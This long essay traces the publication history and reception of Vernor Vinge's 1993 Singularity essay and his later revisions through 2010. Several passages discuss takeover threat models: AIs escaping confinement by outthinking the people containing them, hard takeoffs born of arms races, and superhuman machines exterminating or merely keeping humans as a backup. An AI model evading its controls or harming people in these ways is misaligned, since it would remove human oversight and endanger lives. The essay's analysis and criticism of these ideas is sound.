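NASA's edition was probably the hardest to find. The proceedings came out in December 1993, and according to a library's record of the volume, depository libraries, which receive government publications for free, got it on microfiche. Readers there needed a machine to enlarge the tiny photographs of the pages.

NASA now offers the volume through its online report server. The entry lists September 2013 as the acquisition date, but the entry came from an older database, so that date doesn't show when the volume first went online. The entry also labels the whole volume a work of the US government, which doesn't fit Vinge's essay, since he worked for a state university in California and claimed the copyright himself.

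Vinge was in touch with readers online before NASA printed the essay. In his source note, he mentions their suggestions about I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule. Two surviving web copies, one on Hans Moravec's university website and one on a Hungarian site, almost certainly come from the same electronic file. Both contain the broken words "predic ted", "nat ure" and "mi ght", which two typists are unlikely to have produced independently. The Hungarian copy is plain text, with extra spaces added to make the lines equally wide.

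Moravec's copy contains the text published in the magazine Whole Earth Review, although its heading could lead readers to expect the original. According to the heading, Vinge presented the original version at the symposium, and a slightly changed one appeared in the magazine. A copy on a fan site, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, has the longer text and its abstract, so people who discussed the essay online had not necessarily read the same version.

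The copies also mention that NASA sponsored the symposium, so readers can easily mistake the forecast for NASA's own. But the foreword to NASA's proceedings doesn't endorse the forecast.

### What Whole Earth Review changed

Whole Earth Review grew out of the Whole Earth Catalog, the guide to tools and self-sufficient living that Stewart Brand started in 1968. In his introduction to Vinge's article, Brand writes that the idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. Brand was guest-editing an issue and asked Vinge to write about his current views. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, which he later revised and sent in. The revised version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue under the title "Technological Singularity". One online bibliography lists the magazine article under the longer NASA title, although the two texts differ.

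Brand recommended the essay without committing himself to its forecast. He was persuaded that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions and expectations, "whether or not" a point was coming beyond which everything would be unrecognisable. He also approved of the essay's many references to science fiction, and could think of no other technical paper with so many.

Ray Kurzweil's website later reprinted the longer text as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993), so the changes, some only a few words long, are easy to trace.

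| Longer text | Whole Earth Review |
|---|---|
| "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change" | "We are on the edge of change" |
| "Based largely on this trend" | "Based on this trend" |
| "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity" | "It's fair to call this event a singularity" |

It isn't clear whether Vinge or an editor made these cuts, and the reason may just have been to save space. Together, the cuts make Vinge sound more certain than he did in Ohio.

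The magazine also cut several longer passages. It left out Vinge's suggestions that a dog's mind might have human insights if someone cleverly rewired it, and that software for running meetings could strengthen whoever made the rules. It also omitted Good's Meta-Golden Rule, the dream of a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, and Vinge's wish to become one of the "benevolent gods" himself. These cuts removed some of both his hope and his doubt, but the magazine kept his reasons why the Singularity might never happen and all eleven of his projects for amplifying human intelligence.

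Whole Earth Review also left out the abstract, which contains the often-quoted prediction that the human era will end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. The main text still included the thirty-year forecast and the dates 2005 and 2030.

The magazine changed how the essay cited its sources. It printed twelve numbered notes, none of them to fiction, and moved the novels and stories to a separate list at the end. Readers could still see how much science fiction Vinge had used, but not which story supported which sentence.

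### The Wired interview

Kevin Kelly had edited Whole Earth Review before he became executive editor of Wired, a glossy new magazine about digital technology. In *All power to the robots*, Durham (1995) wrote that Kelly had come a long way from a magazine that had preached the simple life and respect for nature. Kelly interviewed Vinge for Wired's June 1995 issue, so the same small circle of Californian editors brought Vinge to the readers of both magazines.

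Kelly's introduction, reposted in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), begins with Vinge's novella *True Names* rather than the Singularity. Kelly writes that many Internet veterans credited the novella with shaping their ideas about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Wired's readers were arguing about these questions in 1995, which helps explain why the magazine was interested in Vinge.

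Wired reported in its headline that Vinge expected machines to soon rule people as people have ruled other animals. His own statement, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database of early forecasts about the Internet, was more careful. He called his vision "very narrow": *if* people ever made machines as smart as humans, they would soon make smarter ones, and that would end the human era. He compared this to the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, and the headline writer turned the comparison into a prediction about who would rule.

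In this short version Vinge mentioned only machines, leaving out the networks, brain links and biology of the 1993 essay. He still wanted greater intelligence for himself, however, and told Wired that his dream in life was "to be a whole lot smarter". He also said that technology was close enough to being out of control that human intervention had become "a weaker and weaker constraint". He nevertheless saw technology as part of nature, calling it "one with biology".

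Vinge told Wired that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and this sentence had a large effect on the later debate. The essay is less absolute. It says that science fiction writers found their extrapolations leading to "the unknowable", and that the event may be "a greater unknown" when it comes. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen began his critique with the Wired passage, and Hanson also attacked the phrase "completely unknowable", so much of their argument was with the interview rather than the essay.

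### The Extropians

The Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, low intelligence and other human limits, knew of the Singularity before Vinge wrote his essay. According to *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, a draft glossary that a member posted in December 2001, Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept. The term "singularity" therefore predates the 1993 essay, and the Extropians must have got the idea from Vinge's fiction, his January 1983 Omni column or one another. Hanson overlooks the column in his introduction, where he calls the 1993 essay Vinge's first article on the topic.

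"Singularitarian" originally meant someone who expects the Singularity, but later came to mean someone who works to bring it about. The word's entry on the online forum LessWrong credits the narrower meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge, by contrast, had asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and found several of the possible outcomes horrifying.

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote his first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity", in 1996. He illustrated the runaway with a calculation. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as people take over the work. The first doubling still takes them two years, but they now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The times add up as follows:

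2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After four years the speed would exceed any limit. The sum is correct, but it assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last.

Hanson examined the calculation in September 1998. He argued that if progress depended on how much thinking went into it, doubling the number of people in computer research next year should halve the doubling time, and he didn't think anyone expected that. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without any such effect on computers. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to prove anything. He considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the *quality* of thought.

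He was also extremely confident. He wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date, not a prediction.

Even on the Extropians' list, not everyone took the idea so literally. In late 1996 Yudkowsky was helping draft a letter to attract outsiders, and he wanted to leave out the word "Extropian" where possible. He wrote that they were promoting the idea of the Singularity, "not the cult phenomenon". Someone replied under the name Twirlip of Greymist, borrowed from a correspondent in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. *Re: Extropian Form Letter* suggested that "Singularity" might be a poetic term, no more accurate than "sunrise".

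In the same messages, people had already lost track of where the idea came from. Yudkowsky doubted a claim that it came from one of Vinge's novels, because he had first met it in a postscript to a story whose title he gave as "Run, Bookworm, Run!". Twirlip thought he was right, but both had missed the Omni column.

### A satire and two books

Mockery began within months of the magazine version. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an anonymous piece from the spring 1994 issue of Science Fiction Eye, a small critical magazine, that treats enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness. Sufferers talk excitedly about it, dismiss genetic engineering as "Obsolete", and explain how pointless it is to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics, even though Vinge's forecast depends on hardware that people in microelectronics have to build. Hanson and Anders Sandberg made much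 the same complaint seriously in 1998, objecting that belief in an unknowable future stopped people from thinking.

In *The Stone Canal* (1996), the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod reversed Vinge's argument. A character insists that people must control, or at least contain, any artificial intelligence able to improve itself, and promises that "the day will come when we control the Singularity", as people learned to control fire, lightning and nuclear energy. Vinge had argued that confinement would fail because the AI would outthink the people confining it. The comparison doesn't answer him, because fire, lightning and nuclear energy can't think. MacLeod also gave critics the phrase "the rapture for nerds", which compares the Singularity to the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to take the faithful to heaven.

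The Australian writer Damien Broderick was much more sympathetic to Vinge's idea. In *The Spike* (1997), one of the first books on the subject, he renamed the singularity "the Spike" because the rising curve of technology would look like a spike on a graph. The new name was vivid, but it emphasised the speed of progress rather than the superhuman minds Vinge had focused on.

Broderick's dates were also later than Vinge's, which ended in 2030. The dictionary quotes him as expecting the upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". A year later, in his comment for Hanson, he gave a range that began in 2020. He regretted that this was so close to the dates religious believers had set for the end of the world, and he asked for "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence.

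### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. To focus the discussion on one person's views, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each. On 17 August, he told the Extropians' list that thirteen had responded and that Vinge would reply by 1 September (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Anyone could then join a debate on the list from 6 to 20 September.

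The thirteen invitees who commented were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson himself, who was on his own list of invitees. The 21 who did not comment included Kevin Kelly and seven people Vinge had cited in the essay: I. J. Good, Eric Drexler, Freeman Dyson, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Gunther Stent and Frank Tipler.

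Hanson did not invite Roger Penrose or John Searle, whose arguments against thinking machines Vinge had also cited. This probably affected which objections the commentators raised. Vinge noted in his replies that most people he talked to doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human, whereas these commentators mainly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. They had been chosen from people who took the subject seriously, so they had little reason to repeat the most common objection.

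They disagreed about the definition of "singularity", as Bostrom's and Sandberg's classifications showed, and about how fast the change would happen. Yudkowsky thought the last stage might take a fraction of a second. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he wrote, more plainly than in the 1993 essay, that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it.

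Sullivan thought that a broad-minded person could follow any idea, including those of a superhuman mind, given enough time and information. He compared a superhuman and a human to two computers with different amounts of memory. David Deutsch would later defend a similar position. In the open debate, Sullivan added that the Singularity had already happened, because language, money, writing and law let people form companies that do things no individual can understand.

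Another dispute was about who would take part. Benford, who thought something would always hold the runaway back, expected most of humanity to stay behind. Sandberg was less sure, arguing that nobody gets very far ahead if inventions spread faster than new ones appear. His example was mobile phones. In the 1980s only rich Swedes had them, and people called them *yuppie-nalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one. Sandberg also thought a small group would lack the specialists it needed to outpace everyone else in every field. This is a good argument about human inventors, but a group with superhuman machines might not need the specialists.

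Vinge replied that advanced and backward places might come to be only a city block apart. He also imagined a case in which a slight lead would matter a great deal. Two states are each trying to build a superhuman mind, and each believes the first to succeed will win forever. As they spy on each other with ever better technology, the race shortens to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

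Vinge enclosed with his replies a short piece he had written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?" It revises one of the bleakest parts of his essay. He writes that people fear the Post-Human era because they reason from how humans treat animals, as he had done in 1993. He now thought that bacteria and business corporations were better models. Bacteria share useful traits, as he had already mentioned in Ohio, and when a company fails, its staff usually take what they know to another one. Competition between superhuman minds might work the same way, with the losers continuing to take part. The weakness of the company model is that bankrupt firms do sometimes ruin people, and that the surviving firms want the staff only because they are useful.

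Vinge took part in the open debate through messages that Hanson forwarded. On 7 September Hanson, saying he was wearing his "participant hat", had asked Vinge to clarify his claims about timing. Vinge's answer on 16 September restated the two points to which he had reduced his idea and listed several possible scenarios. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but Hanson complained that he would not elaborate on or defend them.

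Hanson was right that the two points did not address how fast the change would be. Vinge had offered some reasons to expect a fast change, including his comparison with evolution, but he treated them as conjectures, so Hanson had no firm claim to test. People who read only the essay saw the exponential runaway and the transition of a month or two, but not the more modest version, which remained on Hanson's web page.

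In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had "noticed" the Singularity rather than invented it, and that his own question was about "*Earth's* Singularity", not Vinge's opinions. Hanson had chosen Vinge's version because the general idea had come to mean different things to different people. On 18 September Yudkowsky parodied the whole debate, himself included, in the style of the King James Bible. Each man in the parody sees the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it". The economist foresees a fast but knowable change, much like earlier revolutions. The science fiction writers, who have watched great projects fail for lack of money, expect the superintelligent to fail for lack of infrastructure. Two days later Porter announced that he had settled the remaining questions by flipping a coin.

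### Kurzweil's republication

In 2001 Ray Kurzweil's website republished the essay, bringing it to a new audience. The site retitled it "What is the Singularity?", originally the heading of the first part, and dropped the subtitle about surviving in the Post-Human era. It restored Vinge's longer text, including the passages on the willing servant, the Meta-Golden Rule and Usenet's "group mind", but again left out the abstract.

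The introduction now above the essay must be more recent, because it mentions *Rainbows End*, a novel Vinge published in 2006. According to the introduction, Vinge expected the creation of superhuman *artificial* intelligence to end the human era. The essay also describes three other routes to superhuman intelligence, and Vinge thought people would very likely reach it more easily by building on their own minds.

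## Vinge's second thoughts, 2000 to 2010

While Kurzweil's website was bringing new readers to the 1993 essay, Vinge was rethinking parts of it in interviews and talks. He kept the dates and the central claim, but he found a better argument against his own forecast, paid more attention to how long the transition would take, and became somewhat more hopeful about what superhuman machines would do with people.

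### The comments of 2001 and 2003

In the January 2001 Locus interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge again said his idea differed from von Neumann's in its cause, which was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". By 2008 he had gone further, telling Orban that without such minds, progress probably wouldn't become too fast for people to understand.

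In 2003 Vinge annotated the essay for the magazine Whole Earth. He still thought the range from 2005 to 2030 was reasonable, but he corrected one of his reasons for confidence. In 1993 biology had seemed the only route to superhuman intelligence that didn't need better computers. He now added that biology indirectly depends on them too, so a halt in hardware progress would delay all four routes.

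He also reread I. J. Good's paper and found it "even more insightful" than the passage he had quoted. He credited Good with proposing chess teams of humans and computers, a credit missing from the 1993 text.

In 1993 Vinge had mainly considered two reasons the Singularity might not happen: machines might be unable to think, or the brain might be far more powerful than engineers supposed. In his most important later comment, he wrote that he had missed the strongest argument against it, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware and still be unable to organise the parts. They would attempt larger and larger software projects and fail because of the complexity. They would also not learn enough from biology to "teach" a machine or let it develop like an embryo.

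Vinge told Blaschke around this time that his opinions had not changed substantially, except on how likely each route was. His definition had not changed, but a programmer who accepted his new argument would have much more reason to doubt the forecast than a reader of the original essay.

### Software and the logarithm of hardware

Vinge summed up the argument with Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, a half-serious rule he had proposed to Max More in 1998. Under this rule, software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power.

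Suppose the best possible software for a computer with 1,000 units of power has an effectiveness of 10. Under the Counterpoint, each thousandfold gain in hardware power adds another 10. If hardware power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years.

| Years from the start | Hardware power | Best software effectiveness | Gain over the previous 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | |
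| 15 | 1 million | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 1 billion | 30 | 50% |
| 45 | 1 trillion | 40 | 33% |

Each step requires a thousand times as much computing power as the one before and makes less difference to the user, so Vinge expected demand for better hardware to weaken. Research on new chip materials would also suffer, because it depends on good software, and so hardware would eventually stop improving.

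The Counterpoint is a serious obstacle to a runaway only in combination with some physical or economic limit on hardware. If better software also sped up hardware design, so that doubling the effectiveness halved the time to the next thousandfold gain, the steps in the table would take 15, 7.5 and 5 years, and progress would accelerate. But to reach an effectiveness of 100, engineers would need hardware 10<sup>27</sup> times as powerful as what they started with, and physical limits would almost certainly stop them first.

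Vinge (2005) took this argument to an audience of programmers that April, at a conference of USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. He began by advising them not to believe any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. This is awkward advice from someone who had based his own dates largely on a hardware trend. He still presented the Singularity as the most likely future that wasn't a disaster, but he set it beside three others:

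- Computers disappear, because almost everything has come to rely on semiconductors and a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, destroys them.
- Hardware levels off, and programmers spend their careers digging through old software.
- Governments use cheap computers everywhere to enforce the law everywhere.

Vinge also described what programming might become if the Singularity was on its way. Engineers would keep their old methods for problems they could specify exactly. For very large projects, where customers can't say what they want but are sure they will recognise it, programming would become an exercise in evolution, embryology or teaching. He noted that people had long worked on neural networks and similar methods, and thought the hardware might finally be good enough. He expected the results to waste huge amounts of computing power in ways nobody could easily trace, and wondered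 about trusting lives to such systems. This prediction has held up better than anything else in the talk, since developers still struggle to explain what the computation inside a trained model is doing.

### Soft and hard takeoff

In the 2003 comments, Vinge wrote that good planning might make a difference only if the Singularity came slowly. He called the transition to superhuman control a hard takeoff if it took a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff if it took decades, or perhaps more than a century. In a September 2005 talk at the Accelerating Change conference, he revised these figures to perhaps less than 100 hours for a hard takeoff and years for a soft one.

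A transition of three months is neither hard nor soft by these definitions, though it would be nearly as difficult to manage as one of four days. In 1993 Vinge guessed that people would be in the Post-Human era a month or two after the event, or perhaps a day or two. A day or two would be a hard takeoff, but he never named a transition that takes a month or two.

Vinge titled one of his slides "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He was nervous about any change as large as the Singularity, but saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff because it would be more like a natural disaster than a social change. The warning signs would be like those before an earthquake or an avalanche, from which people can rarely tell when to leave. If a hard takeoff took 100 hours, few governments could agree on a policy before it was over.

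He suggested that it might start as a side effect of some innocent experiment, or that a company might set it off, perhaps inadvertently, while promoting a product. It might also come as the climax of a military arms race, a possibility he had described to Hanson's commentators in 1998 and called the most nightmarish form in 2003. Treaties between governments would do little to prevent the first two, because nobody involved would be trying to take over anything.

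Vinge never gave a probability for a hard takeoff. In 1998 he ranked a very sudden transition as the most likely outcome, but in March 2008 he told Orban only that he found it less implausible than most of his friends did. He published his reasons that June in a special issue of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported that he thought the Singularity would probably be a hard takeoff, but in the passage it reprinted he writes only of its "possibility". He imagines researchers trying variations of a general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours.

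He supported this with two examples. The first was the Slammer worm of 2003, a malicious program that by his recollection reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about 20 minutes. The second was the rise of humans. Even before farming, people could learn to hunt a new animal far faster than natural selection could produce a new predator, and a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals might be faster again by a similar factor.

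Neither example gives much support for a hard takeoff. Slammer spread quickly by copying itself, but the copies did not improve, and a hard takeoff requires improvement as well as copying. Early humans spread over the Earth quickly by the standards of evolution, but they still took tens of thousands of years. The comparison makes it plausible that superhuman minds would be much faster than we are, but not that they would need hours instead of years.

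### Amplification and the Internet again

Vinge still thought it futile to ban research, so in 2005 he looked for something that would make a soft takeoff more likely. He returned to intelligence amplification (IA), for which he had proposed projects in 1993. He gave three reasons:

- Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without any thought of the Singularity.
- It might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached.
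- With the Internet, it might let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice.

Vinge admitted that keeping up "might not slow the transition". His reasons therefore don't quite match the heading he gave them, "Trying for a soft takeoff". Amplified researchers and a well-informed public could steer a slow transition better, but they wouldn't necessarily make it slow, and they might even speed it up by making research more productive.

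Vinge's friend Mike Gannis feared IA for the reason Vinge had given in 1993, that humans carry "bloody baggage" from evolution which a new machine need not have. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the argument, except for Gannis's trust in himself. He now proposed that governments encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible share the benefits.

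The second remedy rests on Vinge's confidence in large numbers of people. He told Orban that hundreds of millions of people were now connected, almost all of them had goodwill, and together they had more wisdom and intelligence than any elite. In his view, suppression would leave the technology to the military and a few insiders, and the planning to self-appointed experts who were often "self-selected for incompetence". He thought free markets also helped because people vote with their own money.

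This is a better argument for openness than for safety. A large public often knows more than a small committee, but it takes longer to reach a decision, and nobody could consult it during a hard takeoff. Even if almost everyone means well, that may not be enough when a few people can do enormous damage, a danger Vinge raised elsewhere.

### Futures without the Singularity

On 15 February 2007 Vinge gave a talk in San Francisco, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years. He thought that events after a Singularity would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, making it impractical to plan that far ahead. He therefore talked about futures without a Singularity, in which such planning would matter.

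All of the scenarios begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody learns to write the software. Vinge describes projects that fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide. Moore's law then fails for lack of demand, though no physical barrier is in sight. Data storage keeps improving the longest, because its structure is simple and repetitive. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases that they can't properly use, and Vinge imagines elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

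This resembles the end of progress Vinge had described in 1993, but he now thought that people would still have a great deal to discover if computing stagnated. He cited "Edelson's Law", named after Steve Edelson, the idea that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. If the flow of new data slowed, people would have thousands of years to catch up on them.

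Vinge then compared three long-term futures on a graph of human population against technological power. According to Stewart Brand's summary for the foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the power scale ran from 0.3 kilowatts for early humans to 13 gigawatts for the largest modern power plants.

In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the few survivors dwindle to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of some published claims about nuclear winter, but pointed out that under MAD very able people work on ways to cause ever greater destruction. He could think of no other threat in which people apply their genius so directly to destroying humanity.

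"The Golden Age" is the hopeful scenario. Population falls peacefully, to about three billion in Brand's account, and everyone becomes prosperous. Vinge wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about what happens then. As they aged, they would also remember the distant past. Even in this scenario, he thought, humans would probably become something greater after 20,000 years or more.

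In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation falls and recovers again and again. Nobody knows how deep the falls would be or how long recovery would take, but the worst could kill everyone. The most useful people would be archaeologists, and programmers who could salvage old software. Brand reports that Vinge thought this scenario the most probable of the three. In his notes, Vinge says only that it is much more plausible than the Golden Age, and doesn't compare it with nuclear war.

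### Space settlement as insurance

Vinge thought humanity's main weakness was inexperience, since we have only one civilisation to learn from. Doctors learned what causes heart disease partly by following thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades. We can't study civilisations this way until there are more of them. He therefore called self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth the best hope for long-term survival. Over thousands of years, hundreds of them might exchange their histories by radio.

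They would also spread the risk. If each of three civilisations had a 20% chance of collapse in a given century, and their fates were independent, the chance that all three would collapse would be 0.8%. Independence would be hard to achieve, because a settlement that needed spare parts from Earth would fail along with it.

Vinge blamed the lack of progress on the price of reaching orbit, which he put at $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, about the same as in 1980. He wanted people to reject any major plan for humans in space that didn't first aim to cut that price at least tenfold. He had ended the Ohio panel in 1993 with much the same wish. He conceded one serious objection, that cheap access to space comes very close to being a weapon of mass destruction. But he thought the long-term gain was worth the short-term danger, which he hoped would be small.

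Vinge thought settlements would probably matter after the Singularity too, but in ways nobody could yet imagine. He did not propose them as a way to escape it.

### "The most likely non-catastrophic outcome"

In his notes for the talk, Vinge warned anyone reading them out of context that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. Brand's summary calls it simply "the most likely outcome", which is a much stronger claim. If the chance of catastrophe were 60%, the Singularity 25%, and everything else 15%, the Singularity would be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but the odds would still be three to one against it.

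Vinge took the catastrophes seriously. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview Reason published the same year, he listed what might prevent the Singularity, putting nuclear war between states first, failure to "connect the parts" second, and a badly wrong estimate of the brain's power third. He doubted that governments could block the Singularity except by blowing up the world, though he thought they might pervert it.

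Vinge had also become less worried that AIs would exterminate people. According to Brand's summary, he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a fallback, since we can function without being massively connected. In the discussion afterwards, Vinge answered "about four hours" when Brand asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to want us around.

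The answer was probably half a joke, but it fits a hard takeoff, and it isn't very comforting. A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would experience those four hours as more than 450 years. Vinge also gives no reason why wisdom should arrive so soon after power, or at all. And keeping humanity as a backup wouldn't require eight billion people. A few thousand on a reserve would do, or perhaps frozen embryos and instructions, so the argument offers more hope for the species than for anyone alive. Vinge replied "No guarantees" when Reason suggested that the Singularity might not be very pleasant.

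### Bruce Sterling's objection

Bruce Sterling, also a science fiction writer, had discussed the Singularity in the foundation's series in June 2004, before Vinge did. Vinge admired Sterling's work and cited his story "Maneki Neko" as a picture of how an intelligent Internet might gradually enter daily life, but Sterling was much harder on Vinge's idea. In *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) called it "an end-of-history notion" that, like most such notions, was "showing its age". He said that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had grown wildly but water networks hadn't, and the Singularity now felt like something from the dot-com bubble, with no business model.

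The objection about the date is poor, because Vinge had said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005. The objection about the missing business model looks even weaker today, when companies spend enormous sums on AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Sterling's complaint about definitions is much stronger. He thought that people who never define intelligence can easily "divide by zero" and conclude that it will grow at infinite speed. He also used Vinge's own words against him, since he thought the phrase about a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed, described the present very well.

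Sterling identified three earlier developments that had seemed like singularities: the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. People had expected the bomb to begin a new era, but it had become just another tool and another problem. If something like the Singularity did happen, he expected there to be several, on different schedules, and he expected people who lived through them to find most things banal. This is close to Moravec's view that the change would make sense to the people living through it. But none of the three could invent anything, and the ability to invent is Vinge's whole reason for expecting the Singularity to be different.

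Sterling worried about the industrialisation of human thought and considered how people might slow it down. Scientists could reward restraint with their highest honours, such as a Nobel Prize for giving up dangerous research. Commercial work could destroy the field's prestige, though the research would still be dangerous. Or a new technology might level a few cities, and a world government would then hunt down the people who worked on it. Vinge assumed that no ban could last, but he never examined what people would accept after a disaster on that scale.

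Sterling was blunter in a later commentary, quoted in Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*: "It's just not happening." He wrote that hardware was not on an exponential path and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. He was wrong about hardware, which kept improving exponentially. Nobody can settle his claim about self-awareness without an agreed test for it.

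### The position in 2010

Several contributors to IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) also doubted the Singularity. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, described himself as a sceptic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected a period of gradual change rather than an event, with no truly intelligent machines before 2030. Vinge agreed that anyone who uses trends to make outright forecasts risks embarrassment, but he stood by 2030, provided that no catastrophe stopped progress first. This condition, missing in 1993, makes the forecast a little harder to refute, but not unfairly so, since a catastrophe such as nuclear war could not be made up to excuse a failed forecast.

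He now listed five routes instead of four. The fifth, which he had added by 1998 and now called "Digital Gaia", was very large numbers of small processors working together. He thought a superhuman Internet would leave the most room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened, whereas Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because reality would seem to wake up. His favourite routes changed from year to year. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), he said that embedded networks were advancing quickly while "pure AI has been in eclipse", though he thought the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce some surprises. The surprise came in 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips made for video games began to beat other methods at recognising images.

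Vinge (2010) gave his fullest later statement on 15 July 2010, at an Atlanta conference on applications of AI. The abstract appears in MERLOT's *Species of Mind* (2010), an entry in a catalogue of teaching materials. Vinge argued that humans have always outsourced parts of their thinking, using writing for memory and money to compare the value of very different things. He now expected this habit to lead to several *kinds* of superhuman intelligence.

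| | 1993 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | the same, barring catastrophe |
| What people would create or become | minds of greater than human intelligence | minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension |
| Routes | AI, networks with their users, interfaces, biology | AI, amplification, networks with humanity, Digital Gaia |
| Amplification | probably easier, not clearly safer | hopeful if gradual, not especially safe if abrupt |
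| Closest precedent | the rise of humans | perhaps the Cambrian Explosion |
| Humans afterwards | might become extinct or worse | might be worth keeping as a backup |

The change in wording about intelligence made Vinge's deadline harder to meet. A machine far better than people at mathematics and worse at everything else might have met the 1993 description, but it would not meet the later one, which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge used the stricter wording in 2007 as well, and never mentioned its effect on his deadline.

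Vinge also compared the Singularity to the Cambrian Explosion, which produced a great variety of complex animals within a few million years, about half a billion years ago. He still thought the rise of humans was the most recent comparable event, but it produced only one new kind of mind. He now imagined many kinds arriving within decades, as people succeeded along several routes at once. He wasn't sure all of them would arrive, since the first might block the rest. He noted that humans and their early enhancements are also first movers and might influence how the Singularity begins.

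He supported his hope for humans with an argument from ecology. Complex animals can't survive without much simpler life, such as the bacteria in their guts, and machines might likewise have weaknesses that only biological life could make up for. Even if they had none, disasters can happen to any being, and humans are "the all-purpose backup". But animals never had the chance to redesign themselves to do without bacteria, and superhuman machines might, which weakens the comparison.

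Vinge thought that long-term optimism might depend most on what the unit of natural selection would be, another question from biology. Humans have little chance if whole minds compete and the losers disappear. But if minds can exchange useful pieces, as bacteria exchange genes, something of ours might survive even if we lost. He had no answer in 2010, and suggested that people might have to create one.
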